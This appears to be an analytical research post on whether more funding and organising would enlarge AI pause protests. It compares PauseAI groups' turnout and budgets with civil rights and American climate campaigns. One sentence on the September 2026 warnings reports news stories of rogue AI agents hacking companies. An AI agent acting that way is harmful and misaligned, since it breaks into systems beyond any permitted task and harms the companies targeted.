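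The protest groups argue that they make violence less likely. PauseAI says in its statement that without peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, thinks nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The April suspect is weak evidence for either side. Both groups' moderators discouraged talk of violence, which is the kind of restraint PauseAI describes, but if the suspect attacked the house, it did not stop him. Transformer notes that decades of climate campaigning, often in existential terms, have not led to the wave of attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

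The best evidence that violence can damage a cause comes from the American civil rights era. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Protests where protesters started the violence lowered the Democratic share and shifted news coverage and public concern from civil rights to crime and disorder.

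Wasow estimated how riots affected voting by comparing places with more and less rain after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors, so it made riots less likely for reasons unrelated to local politics. Directly comparing places with and without riots would have been misleading, because they differed in many other ways. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that year, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

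Riots broke out in more than a hundred American cities that spring, so a few attacks by individuals would probably affect voters much less. The firebombing of Altman's home also drew a mixed reaction, with AI safety campaigners condemning it and many other people on social media cheering, according to Transformer. However, people who post jokes about a firebombing are not a representative sample of the public.

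Pause protests did not collapse after the April 2026 attack, and the largest so far took place that November. But they might have grown faster without the attack, and turnout would not show any loss of support among people who were never likely to march. A poll that asked the same people about a pause before and after the attack would be much better evidence.

The attack did damage reputations, but not only those of protest groups. Garry's List blamed an ideology "amplified by billions in funding", although nearly all AI safety money had gone to research and other insider work. So funders who avoided protest groups could still be blamed for violence. Leicht himself thinks the field was badly hurt by one of the insiders' own funders, Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to effective altruist causes whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud.

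Insider organisations can also face controversy over the people they hire. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, appointed the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

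### Do peaceful marches carry the same risks?

Most of this evidence does not apply to a lawful march from the BBC to Downing Street. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people objected to tactics they saw as harmful or highly disruptive, and Wasow found that nonviolent protest helped its cause. Police or white mobs often attacked civil rights marchers, which won the marchers sympathy. A quiet march in London would not win that sympathy, so pause campaigners are unlikely to gain as much, but there is no reason in this research to expect that marching would seriously hurt their cause.

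Polarisation is a more reasonable fear. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that as the evidence for human-caused climate change grew stronger, half of the American public became more sceptical of it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners must avoid polarisation "at all costs". If Republicans came to see a pause as a Democratic policy, or the reverse, insiders would lose access whenever the party opposed to it won.

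The climate example does not show that marches cause polarisation. American Democrats and Republicans were already moving apart on climate change in the late 1990s, long before the largest climate marches, so party leaders and industry campaigns are more likely causes. Both Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have opposed the AI industry. Politicians could still make the issue partisan, and a movement would make that easier by allying itself closely with either man, but it can hold marches without doing so.

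Better evidence supports the fear of losing control of the message. A crowd large enough to influence politicians will contain many people who care more about jobs or data centres than about extinction, and some organisers will adopt those priorities. PauseAI's leaders try to limit this by making local groups sign up to founding documents and by keeping the right to withdraw the PauseAI name. Those rules bind only PauseAI's own groups, so they did not apply to Extinction Rebellion's march in December 2026.

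Refusing to fund a movement does not solve this problem, because other people can build one. International Business Times reported 16 protests planned in 16 countries over two days in November 2026, amid a growing backlash against data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI and that organised constituencies will shape them. He told Transformer that if AI safety groups stay out of politics, their concerns "will be left out". By not funding organising, funders avoided some responsibility for what protesters might say but gave up most of their influence over it.

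The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, lobbies officials itself and, according to Goldman, is also PauseAI's largest single funder. If funding protest reduces an organisation's access to politicians, the institute's lobbyists should already be getting fewer meetings.

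## Has more organising effort produced larger AI protests?

In its first two years, PauseAI UK drew fewer than 50 people to each of its protests. Its director began spending most of his time on the group in spring 2025, and about 300 people marched in February 2026. This is the clearest sign so far that organising increases turnout. Later evidence gives the investment explanation less support. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign in September 2026, but at most about 1,000 marched in November, and a broader coalition drew no more in December.

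### One year of full-time organising in Britain

Before that spring, the director had run PauseAI UK mostly alone. Over the next year, a deputy director joined him and several volunteers took over parts of the work. The group's record protest turnout rose to about 60 people in June 2025 and to about 300 in February 2026.

Effort rose before attendance did, which fits the investment explanation. PauseAI also paid the group's costs from its international budget, not with money from British supporters. Reverse causation is therefore less of a worry than usual, though PauseAI may have paid for staff in London because interest there was already strong.

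Other things changed in the same year. Pull the Plug and other partner groups brought at least half of February's marchers, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI was in the news. PauseAI's organising director spoke about autonomous weapons at the march. Social Change Lab research that Transformer saw suggests that such weapons are likelier than any other AI topic to make people feel threatened.

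If half of the marchers came through PauseAI, its turnout was at least three times its old record. If only a quarter did, its turnout was about one and a half times the record, an increase that a year of rising worry about AI could explain without any extra organising. PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to be the main cause of its growth, and sees its job as making use of existing concern.

### Britain, France and Germany

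PauseAI's three best-documented national groups all have full-time organisers. Comparing them can show whether groups with more members or branches draw bigger crowds, but not what happens when a group has no full-time organiser.

| Group | Organisers | Members and branches | Largest known crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A director and deputy, on a budget of about £100,000 a year | About 100 people who reliably turn up | 500 to 1,000 (November 2026) |
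| France | Staff on the group's own payroll | More than 100 paying members; ten new local groups in about six months | No count |
| Germany | Full-time organisers, at least one of them a volunteer | 15 local groups | About 90 (November 2026) |

The French group is probably the best organised. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, spent most of his two unpaid years building it, and it now covers its own costs. It has roughly one paying member for every week he worked, although he also did much else then and others helped. His work came before the members' money, which is further evidence that effort can create support as well as follow it.

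It is unclear whether that support leads to large protests. Da Rui and Fournes report that, for a 2026 campaign about jobs, PauseAI France held demonstrations in three cities at once, recruited six partner organisations and generated an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. They give no attendance figures for the demonstrations, and they probably would have if the crowds had been large.

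In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps start each local group. The volunteer plans a first event with local people, travels to the city to help them hand out flyers, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. Some early groups ended when one or two people moved away or got busy. The number of groups therefore depends heavily on organisers' time.

More organising effort may not have produced larger protests. About 90 people came to a rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). That is an average of at most six from each of the 15 local groups. Conditions were good, since the rally was on a Sunday, the day before the government's digital summit began, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had recently signed an international declaration on controlling the most advanced AI models.

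The London march three weeks later was between five and eleven times as large. But PauseAI UK had been holding protests since 2023, while Walsroder Zeitung called a Berlin rally in September 2026 one of the first of its kind in Germany. PauseAI UK had never attracted 90 people at the same stage, so the German group looks large compared with the British one in 2023. The German group also started after AI had become a much bigger news story, which could explain its faster start.

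### Is PauseAI short of money or of willing people?

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI's constraint is "clearly funding rather than demand". Their main evidence is that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer, more than the federation can take in. They were appealing for donations, so even if they are right, they had little reason to dwell on applicants who lost interest.

PauseAI receives 200 applications a month, or 2,400 a year, but has not published what share of applicants become regular activists. If one in ten did, it would gain 240 activists a year, more than twice the number of people PauseAI UK can rely on. If one in a hundred did, it would gain 24, and extra staff would spend most of their time welcoming people who soon left. Until PauseAI began using an email campaigning tool in 2026, it could not track how many supporters took part in anything.

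Da Rui and Fournes concede that some national groups have enough capacity for their newcomers. If a lack of capacity is holding the other groups back, the groups with enough should be growing faster.

Their model of growth also fits poorly with their request for money. They want each organiser to train others, who then train more, so that the movement can grow without central hiring. If volunteers could do this cheaply, a lack of money would matter mainly at the start. A critic commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that the group would need about six years to reach the 10,000 dedicated volunteers it hopes for, if it started with between five and ten and doubled every seven months, as its protests supposedly do.

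Readers of the fundraising appeal supplied evidence for both explanations. One software developer had worried about AI since 2025 but done nothing until January 2026, when a talk filmed at PauseAI's first conference persuaded him to join. He went to the second conference in February, and by March he had quit his job to volunteer full-time. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled a politician's aide telling him that no constituent had ever raised AI, although polls showed that most Australians were concerned about it. He concluded that concern does not automatically lead people to contact anyone. In both cases, people who already cared needed a push from an organisation, which fits the investment explanation, but people who joined and stayed are the most likely to tell such stories.

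Another Australian volunteer estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supported funding PauseAI. But he found it odd that surveys showed people wanted to slow AI down, yet PauseAI's public statement against superintelligence had won far less support than a similar one from the Future of Life Institute. He suggested that people might agree with PauseAI but not want to be associated with it.

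Fournes replied that his group had low reach, not a low reputation, and that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. Their exchange is an example of the dispute between the two explanations. Neither man could settle it, because the institute has more famous supporters as well as more money.

Donors can also be reluctant for reasons other than neglect. One reader refused to give to PauseAI while it shared a name with PauseAI US, whose director he accused of repeated personal attacks on people in AI safety. Another was considering a donation to PauseAI US partly because of the director's confrontational style.

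At least one claim in the appeal seems to be wrong. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to February's march because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask" during the assembly afterwards. A marcher who was there replied that nobody appeared to change their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. This is a reason to want the volunteer figures from a source other than the fundraisers, though it does not discredit those figures.

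### What went into the three London marches

| March | Main organisers | Known preparation | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Mad Youth Organise, Assemble | Online registration, speakers, an assembly with free food | About 300 |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI | A large new list of sign-ups from September; a training conference in London in the second half of the year | 500 to 1,000 |
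| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Buses, placard-making, university campaigning, an assembly | Hundreds |

February's march drew more people than its organisers seem to have expected. South West Londoner's *Pressing pause on AI* reported beforehand that more than 100 people planned to come. PauseAI's professional team deserves only part of the credit, since da Rui and Fournes say most of the planning happened before the new leadership took over in December 2025.

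PauseAI has used conferences to bring people to its protests. *PauseCon London 2025*, which announced its first conference, promised to use "having so many of us together" to hold the group's biggest protest yet. PauseAI UK says that people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, and that it can then direct them to both. In July 2026, *PauseCon London '26* (Jonathan@PauseAI, 2026) invited applications for another conference. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* reports that 107 people attended.

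If all 107 also went on November's march, they made up between a tenth and a fifth of it. Most were probably already committed activists, some of them from abroad. A conference like this makes one crowd bigger by bringing existing supporters to London, so it adds little to the movement's size immediately. It may add more later if the people it trains go home and start groups. Within weeks of the Brussels conference in February, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium.

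Paid promotion probably contributed little to the February march, since PauseAI had still not run a paid campaign by June. There is also no sign that PauseAI UK had more money by November. PauseAI could fund PauseAI UK only until the end of June, and PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 early in its own appeal. If its budget was flat or falling while its crowd doubled or tripled, money did not cause the growth. However, the surge in September may also have brought in donations, and volunteers can give more time even without a larger budget.

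### The cost of a marcher

Dividing PauseAI UK's annual budget of £100,000 by its turnout gives a rough cost per marcher.

| What is counted | Calculation | Cost per marcher |
|---|---|---|
| All of February's crowd | £100,000 ÷ 300 | £333 |
| Half of February's crowd | £100,000 ÷ 150 | £667 |
| November, high count | £100,000 ÷ 1,000 | £100 |
| November, low count | £100,000 ÷ 500 | £200 |
| Growth from February to November, high count | £72,500 ÷ 700 | £104 |
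| Growth from February to November, low count | £72,500 ÷ 200 | £363 |

The last two rows use 8.7 months of the budget, and assume that PauseAI UK kept spending at the same rate after June.

These figures are nearly useless for deciding what to fund. They overstate the cost per marcher by charging the full £100,000 to marches, when it also paid for lobbying, an open letter and work on a parliamentary debate. They also leave out unpaid work, Pull the Plug's spending and the marchers' own train fares, which understates the cost. And because the measure ignores the size of a protest, it ranks PauseAI UK's first, in which two people stood outside Google DeepMind at almost no cost, as the group's most efficient.

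An average is also a poor guide to how many more marchers the next £100,000 would recruit. The first few hundred may be friends of activists and readers of AI safety blogs, who need only a message to turn up. Strangers could cost far more to recruit, or they could cost less if people prefer joining large crowds to small ones.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 bring people out?

In September 2026, the news changed much faster than anyone could have hired organisers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, IBTimes UK reported. Other stories described rogue AI agents hacking companies. By 14 September, AI developers were calling for a slowdown, according to Euronews' *KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst*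 (2026).

PauseAI UK's director told Foot that the message had "suddenly" clicked. Even if "tens of thousands" of sign-ups means only 20,000, the whole federation would have needed more than eight years to receive that many volunteer applications at its earlier rate. Signing up is easier than volunteering, but no organiser had ever had an effect of that size. The number of people willing to do something small for a pause can jump without new staff.

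The protests that month did not show a similar jump. The only one with a count, in San Francisco, drew about two dozen people. The protests also involved some organising. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who had put her degree on hold to volunteer with PauseAI and who helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Even without that organising, a weekday protest at a few days' notice would be a poor test of demand.

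The November march was on a Saturday, and organisers had two months to invite people. On the growth trend that PauseAI UK described before the warnings, about 710 people would have come anyway. If 1,000 people marched, the events of September added about 290 of them, or one for every 70 of the 20,000 sign-ups, but if only 500 marched, those events added none.

This looks like weak demand, but low investment in organising could also explain it. An organisation that could not absorb 200 newcomers a month could not have phoned 20,000 people, and most of them probably received only emails. PauseAI could test which explanation is right by taking 2,000 sign-ups who live near London, phoning a random half before its next march and sending the rest the usual email. One caller speaking to 50 people a day would finish in four weeks. If 10% of the people phoned came and only 2% of the others did, the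 main problem would be a shortage of callers, but if 2% of both groups came, more callers would not help.

### Does advertising fill marches?

The Future of Life Institute has much more money for reaching the public than PauseAI does. Its statement on superintelligence shows that a well-connected organisation can collect a lot of signatures, but the institute does not seem to have published any evidence that its advertising led people to attend a protest. London's crowds grew in 2026, but so did worry about AI, the number of campaign groups and news coverage, so the growth alone does not show whether advertising contributed.

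Two earlier campaigns give reason to expect a small effect. In the Dutch peace campaign of 1983, personal contact motivated people more than flyers and advertisements did. Da Rui and Fournes cite a similar finding from Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed.

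Advertising may work better for a Saturday march through London than for a summer in Mississippi, because a march demands much less of people. The cheapest way to check would be to ask marchers how they heard about it. The institute could claim success if most named an advertisement, but if most named a friend, spending on advertising would be a poor substitute for spending on organisers.

### Did a broader march draw a bigger crowd?

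The 5 December march had advantages that PauseAI's marches lacked. Extinction Rebellion has years of experience bringing people to London. Two members of Pull the Plug's team work on a campaign in universities. The group held a placard-making evening with free food, and its sign-up form let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Mills reports that the technology lead of the Good Law Project, a British legal campaign group, also took part.

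The marchers' complaints ranged from surveillance to energy use, which should have widened the march's appeal. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about environmental harm made people far more willing to act than reading about extinction did. So both explanations gave reason to expect a bigger crowd than PauseAI's, because the march had stronger grievances and more organising behind it.

The December march did not draw a larger crowd. Turnout was in the hundreds and, because PauseAI's figure of 1,000 is in doubt, the two marches may have been about the same size. Even equal turnout would be disappointing for anyone who thinks AI protests lack only experienced organisers and popular demands.

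The result has other possible causes. People who had marched on 21 November may not have wanted to march again two weeks later, and early December is a busy time. Extinction Rebellion's supporters may not have seen AI as their cause. A march about issues ranging from copyright to data centres may also give each person only a weak reason to attend. The coalition march in February was much larger than any protest PauseAI had organised alone by then, so partners seem to have helped the first time but not the second.

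### Why do data centres fill town halls?

Local opponents of data centres have packed council meetings in American towns with little help from AI safety donors. A petition in Pennsylvania is one sign of how strongly they feel. At first sight, this supports the view that AI protests are small because public demand is low, since people who are angry enough seem to organise themselves.

The grievance is certainly stronger. Residents expect noise, higher electricity bills and pressure on their water supply from a building whose address they know. They also have a better chance of winning. Suppose a resident thinks a data centre would cost her $20,000, mostly in lost house value, and she values the evening she would spend at a meeting at $20. By Olson's reasoning, she should go if her presence has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the result. A chance that high is believable with a small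 council that has to face its voters, but not with a global pause in AI development.

But these residents need less organising, partly because local government does some of it for them. A planning application from a developer usually triggers a public hearing, which the council schedules, hosts and announces, whereas people opposed to superintelligence have no such hearing to attend. Neighbours also already know one another, so many learn of the hearing from a friend.

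Protests that received little AI safety money may still have had substantial resources, because environmental groups, residents' associations and other local bodies have their own staff and mailing lists. Even if an outside network helped in one state, as Garry's List alleges, it would have struggled to create so much anger from nothing.

The crowds also look more impressive because the local populations are small. If 200 of a town's 20,000 adults attend a hearing, turnout is 1%. The same share of British adults would be more than half a million. Organisers of pause protests cannot expect that rate, because most people in the country do not live next to what they oppose.

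Organisers also haven't found an easy way to draw local opponents of data centres into AI protests. One of Pull the Plug's campaigners follows local disputes over data centres and looks for ways to support them, and December's marchers demanded a halt to building new ones. Even with buses to London, the march drew only hundreds of people, which means few of those who would fill a hall to stop a data centre near their homes can have come to oppose data centres in general.

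## How were early climate campaigns funded and staffed?

Climate funders also preferred insider work. From the late 1980s until a major climate bill failed in 2010, American foundations and large environmental groups mostly paid for research, lobbying and negotiations with business. Budgets varied widely among the few groups that mobilised the public. Step It Up began in January 2007 with no money and held about 1,400 events that April. Mostly the same people founded 350.org in 2008. By 2009 it was spending about $2.1 million a year in today's money, more than three times as much as PauseAI and PauseAI US combined.

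### Two decades of insider work

Foundations helped create some of the groups that later led climate campaigning. According to *Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011), a communication scholar's study of climate advocacy, the Ford Foundation paid to launch the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council around 1970. Both groups relied more on lawyers, scientists and economists than on members who would march.

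Their approach had an early success with acid rain. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) recounts how the Environmental Defense Fund worked with President George H. W. Bush's White House on a 1990 law that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade permits to emit it. Emissions fell further than expected and at a lower cost. Environmentalists then hoped to use the same policy, known as cap and trade, to control carbon dioxide. Like the AI safety insiders of 2023, they had good reason to think their methods worked.

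From the 1990s, funders favoured "insider groups" that negotiated with industry over groups that organised the public, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities*, which summarises a study by Nisbet. In 2007, several large foundations published a joint plan, *Design to Win*, after consulting more than 150 experts on climate and energy. Nisbet found only two sentences about communication, media and public perceptions in the plan's 50 pages.

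Foundations then committed much more money, over $1.1 billion across five years, to ClimateWorks, a new foundation that would carry out the plan. Nisbet also examined 1,248 grants, worth $368 million, that nine foundations made between 2008 and 2010. The largest recipient was the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which got $34.6 million. 350.org would have needed about 25 years to spend that much at its 2009 rate.

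### Did the climate bill fail for lack of organising?

The insiders' best chance came after Barack Obama's election in 2008. Large companies and environmental groups had formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to agree on a cap-and-trade bill and press Congress to pass it. The House passed a version by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on the bill in July 2010 because no version could get near the 60 votes needed.

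Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, argues that the campaign lacked organised support outside Washington. Its leaders expected friendly companies to deliver Republican votes and expected advertisements to make the public vaguely favourable, but neither approach worked. Companies could bargain over the bill inside USCAP while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions.

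Her main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, had built a network across the country to press for it. HCAN had $47 million over two years (about $70 million today), including $27 million from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which began paying in early 2008, before Obama was elected. HCAN also required unions and other groups on its steering committee to assign two staff each and contribute at least $500,000 in resources.

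In January 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts and could no longer overcome Republican obstruction. Local groups in Health Care for America Now (HCAN) kept pressing nervous House Democrats to pass health reform. Skocpol thinks Congress would otherwise have abandoned it. When the climate bill ran into trouble that spring, its supporters had no similar network of local groups.

Some of the best support for the investment explanation from outside AI comes from a campaign whose funder deliberately paid for organising before the public fight began. But the climate campaign had organisers too. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) notes that the climate campaign's spending, nearly $100 million by some estimates, paid for grassroots organisers as well as lobbyists. One coalition, Clean Energy Works, had 45 staff and more than 200 field organisers. At $100,000 each,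 200 organisers would cost $20 million a year, about 30 times the combined budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US.

Skocpol argues that these organisers started late and did the wrong work. She dates the launch of Clean Energy Works to the summer of 2009, after the House vote, though Nisbet puts it early that year. Most of the money for public persuasion went on advertisements, and the field staff often staged media events in states whose senators were undecided. HCAN, by contrast, had given existing local groups a common programme and time to build trust. If she is right, a funder who hired hundreds of organisers to campaign on AI a few months before a vote could still get little from them.

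The comparison cannot show how much difference HCAN made, because the two bills differed in so many other ways. Health reform had long been a Democratic priority and offered people a direct benefit, insurance. Its supporters could also finish it with a simple majority in the Senate, while the climate bill needed 60 votes and set Democrats from coal and oil states against others in their party. Skocpol acknowledges these obstacles, and also blames the Republican Party's move to the right. The congressional insiders she interviewed dismissed HCAN's efforts, although they may have known little about what was happening in members' districts.

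There is also evidence of weak demand. Just before the House vote, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. The Environmental Defense Fund's own opinion research found that people cared more about jobs, petrol prices and their families than about the climate. Luers (2013) wrote that most Americans still gave climate change a low priority after more than a decade of efforts to engage them, and partly blamed funders for neglecting the grassroots. But weak demand would also explain the low priority.

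Skocpol was explaining why a law failed, not why marches are small. HCAN helped win a law by getting people to lobby their own representatives, which did not require a huge crowd in one place. A funder persuaded by her argument might therefore pay AI campaigners to organise in politicians' home districts and see no increase in the size of marches in London or San Francisco.

### How much did each side spend?

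Nisbet estimated that national environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while conservative groups and industry associations spent $259 million. He challenged the common view that environmentalists lost because their opponents were richer, and wrote that the push for cap and trade may have been "the best-financed political cause in American history".

Critics attacked these figures at once. Robert Brulle, a sociologist whom Nisbet had asked to review the financial analysis, withdrew his name from the study. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) then set out three main objections.

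Many of Nisbet's figures for climate spending were guesses. For large conservation groups, he assumed that climate and energy made up 10% of all programme spending, which gave about $22 million for the World Wildlife Fund. Thomas Webler, a social scientist, checked the group's tax return and found that it spent only about $20 million on public education on all subjects, including wildlife.

The lobbying totals were also misleading. Nisbet credited the bill's supporters with $229 million, but this included everything companies such as General Electric and BP spent on lobbying, whatever the subject. By a narrower count, environmental groups spent $22.4 million on federal lobbying in 2009 and the oil and gas industry spent $175 million, nearly eight times as much. Nisbet did warn that his totals measured each side's capacity, not its spending on the bill.

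The last objection was that the legal limits on lobbying by charities applied to most of the environmental groups' money. By Nisbet's own estimate, only 19% of their climate spending was free of these limits, compared with about two-thirds or more of their opponents' spending.

The critics had interests too, since Grist's analysis drew on research by the Center for American Progress Action Fund, whose parent think tank supported the bill. Still, their objections are strong enough to make Nisbet's totals poor evidence that environmentalists outspent industry. His figures for individual groups that worked only on climate are more reliable, because he took most of them from tax records and did not have to guess what share of their spending went on climate.

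350.org spent $1.38 million in 2009, or 0.35% of the $394 million that Nisbet estimates was spent on climate. Adding 1Sky, another campaign that tried to build a climate movement, brings the total to $3.8 million, or 1%. If the true amount spent on climate was half of Nisbet's estimate, the two groups' share was about 2%. For a rough comparison, PauseAI and PauseAI US have about 0.08% of AI safety money.

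The climate figure leaves out large groups that also organised their members. The Sierra Club alone spent an estimated $31 million on climate and energy, and some of that supported its volunteers. So AI safety funders have neglected mass organising even more than climate funders did.

### What share of grants reached grassroots groups?

The best-known attempt to measure this neglect is Hansen's *Cultivating the Grassroots*, published in 2012 by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, an American group that scrutinises foundations. It reports that environmental charities with budgets above $5 million made up only 2% of the sector's charities but received half of its contributions and grants in 2009. It also found that only 11% of the environmental grant money given by 701 foundations between 2007 and 2009 advanced "social justice".

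The 11% is the share that went to social justice grants, which Hansen used as a stand-in for organising and policy advocacy on behalf of the least well-off. People sometimes quote it as the share that went to grassroots organising, but the category could include a lawyer who lobbied for poor families and exclude a group that organised well-off students to march about the climate. The figure also covers every environmental cause, from clean water to forests.

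In another survey that Hansen cites, 74% of climate grant money from 196 foundations went to "advocacy, organizing and public policy-related strategies". That category includes lobbying, so organising itself could have received a large part of this money or almost none of it.

The foundations in Hansen's sample gave about $1.6 billion a year to environmental causes, so 11% was around $176 million. If only a tenth of that paid for organising, organisers received $17.6 million a year, over 25 times what PauseAI and PauseAI US spend now, before adjusting for inflation. Environmental organisers could therefore have felt underfunded while having far more money than AI organisers do now.

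Hansen urged funders to put at least a quarter of their environmental grants into grassroots advocacy, organising and civic engagement. She had run an association of environmental funders and was advising a foundation that supported community organising, so she knew the field well but was not neutral. Most large foundations seem to have ignored such advice. Inside Philanthropy reports that they kept to their established approach to policy and technology between 2011 and 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations are losing the fight against climate change* estimates that ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation have together received more than $2.2 billion since 2008, although they spent much of it outside the United States.

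### Earth Day and Step It Up

American environmentalists had mobilised large numbers of people before. Senator Gaylord Nelson proposed the first Earth Day, held on 22 April 1970, hoping to bring the energy of student protests against the Vietnam War to environmental causes. Hansen reports that 10,000 schools and 2,000 colleges organised special classes. The usual estimate is that 20 million people took part, about a tenth of the population.

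A national staff of about 85 promoted the events, with financial help from the United Auto Workers union. With only one employee for every 235,000 participants, teachers, students and local groups must have done nearly all the organising. Nelson later said that his team had neither the time nor the resources to organise 20 million people. Many of the 20 million were pupils who attended a lesson at their own school, which takes much less effort than travelling to a march.

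Climate protests took a long time to draw large crowds. In September 2006, the writer Bill McKibben led a five-day walk across Vermont that ended with about 1,000 people, no more than the highest estimate for PauseAI's march in November 2026. According to newspapers, the walk may have been the largest climate demonstration in the United States until then, even though scientists had been warning Congress about global warming since the 1980s.

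Step It Up broke that record within months. McKibben and six young people from Middlebury College in Vermont asked Americans to hold local events on 14 April 2007 and call for an 80% cut in carbon emissions by 2050. They had "no money or staff" at the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rallying the masses in support of the Earth* (2007), and McKibben thought they would be lucky to get 100 events. In less than a month people had planned more than 550, the Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported. The final total was more than 1,400 events, in all 50 states (Schlickeisen, *Step It Up campaign leads national demonstration*, 2007).

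Reports differ on how long this took. McKibben wrote of 12 weeks of organising, while the magazine GOOD reported that the six had been planning for seven months, which may include preparation before the public launch. GOOD also described them as students in their final year, but Seven Days and Schlickeisen both call them graduates.

Six people working full-time for 12 weeks do about 1.4 years of work in total. At $100,000 a year per organiser, that would cost around $140,000 today, slightly more than PauseAI UK's annual budget. On the longer timetable, it would cost about $350,000, still less than PauseAI US spends in a year. The central team therefore cost about as much as an AI protest group does in a year, but its campaign produced 1,400 events.

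The comparison leaves out most of the work, because local people organised the events themselves. In *Green Activists Stepped It Up*, a column published after the event, McKibben (2007) credited existing environmental groups with helping to make the day a success, and said that people who had never belonged to any group ran many of the rallies. In Keene, New Hampshire, five graduate students organised the rally as a class project, according to the blog of their course, the Environmental Advocacy and Organizing Program (2007). Step It Up's budget included neither the students' labour nor their teaching, which their university in effect paid for.

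Step It Up also asked less of people than a national march does. A supporter in Ohio could spend a morning at an event in her own town. If the average event drew 50 people, the total was 70,000, without any single event needing a large crowd.

The timing was also good. Nisbet notes that public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest in a decade and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had recently come out. But concern was already high when 1,000 people finished the walk across Vermont. The main change over the next seven months was that organisers asked people all over the country to act and made it easy for them. This favours the investment explanation if investment includes staff time, but it also shows that organisers may need very little money when many people are ready to help.

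### From 350.org to the Sunrise Movement

McKibben and much of the Step It Up team founded 350.org in 2008. They named it after 350 parts per million, which some scientists consider the highest safe concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. 350.org raised $1.66 million and spent $1.38 million in 2009, according to Nisbet.

On 24 October that year, 350.org coordinated about 5,200 events in 181 countries. Its entire spending for the year came to $265 per event, or about $400 in today's money. Local volunteers and partner groups bore most of the cost, as they did for Step It Up.

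This money arrived after Step It Up had succeeded, so it cannot have caused that success. It may have let the same team work on a larger scale, but the success also attracted the money, since donors were backing people who had already brought out crowds. PauseAI's supporters could reasonably argue that its growth from two people to several hundred deserves similar backing.

350.org later turned to confrontation. In 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people during two weeks of sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The campaign targeted President Obama because he could refuse the pipeline a permit.

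The first very large American climate march took place on 21 September 2014, shortly before world leaders met in New York for a United Nations summit. Organisers of the People's Climate March first estimated the crowd at 311,000 and later at up to 400,000. 350.org was one of the main organisers, but more than 1,500 organisations took part, including trade unions, churches and groups from neighbourhoods that Hurricane Sandy had flooded two years before. Many of these organisations had their own staff, mailing lists and buses, so 350.org's budget would greatly understate the resources used to organise the march.

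The march also took place while most large foundations were still funding insider work. A movement can evidently reach several hundred thousand people without first winning over its field's biggest funders, provided it finds allies with their own resources.

The Sunrise Movement, which young climate activists launched in 2017, drew small crowds in its first years. Several of its founders had learned to organise in campaigns to make universities sell their fossil fuel investments. In November 2018, about 200 supporters occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, and around 1,000 lobbied and protested at congressional offices the following month. These crowds were similar in size to recent AI protests, but the November sit-in made the Green New Deal, a plan for public spending on clean energy and jobs, a national political issue. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez,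 a newly elected congresswoman, joined the protesters, which brought far more news coverage than 200 people would normally get.

### Were climate groups richer at the same age?

The table compares the climate groups with today's AI groups. Budgets are in 2026 dollars, assuming American prices have risen by about 50% since 2009. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group and year | Age | Yearly budget | Central staff | Largest turnout |
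|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Under 1 year | – | About 85 | About 20 million across the country |
| Step It Up, 2007 | 3 months | None at launch | 6 graduates and McKibben | Over 1,400 local events |
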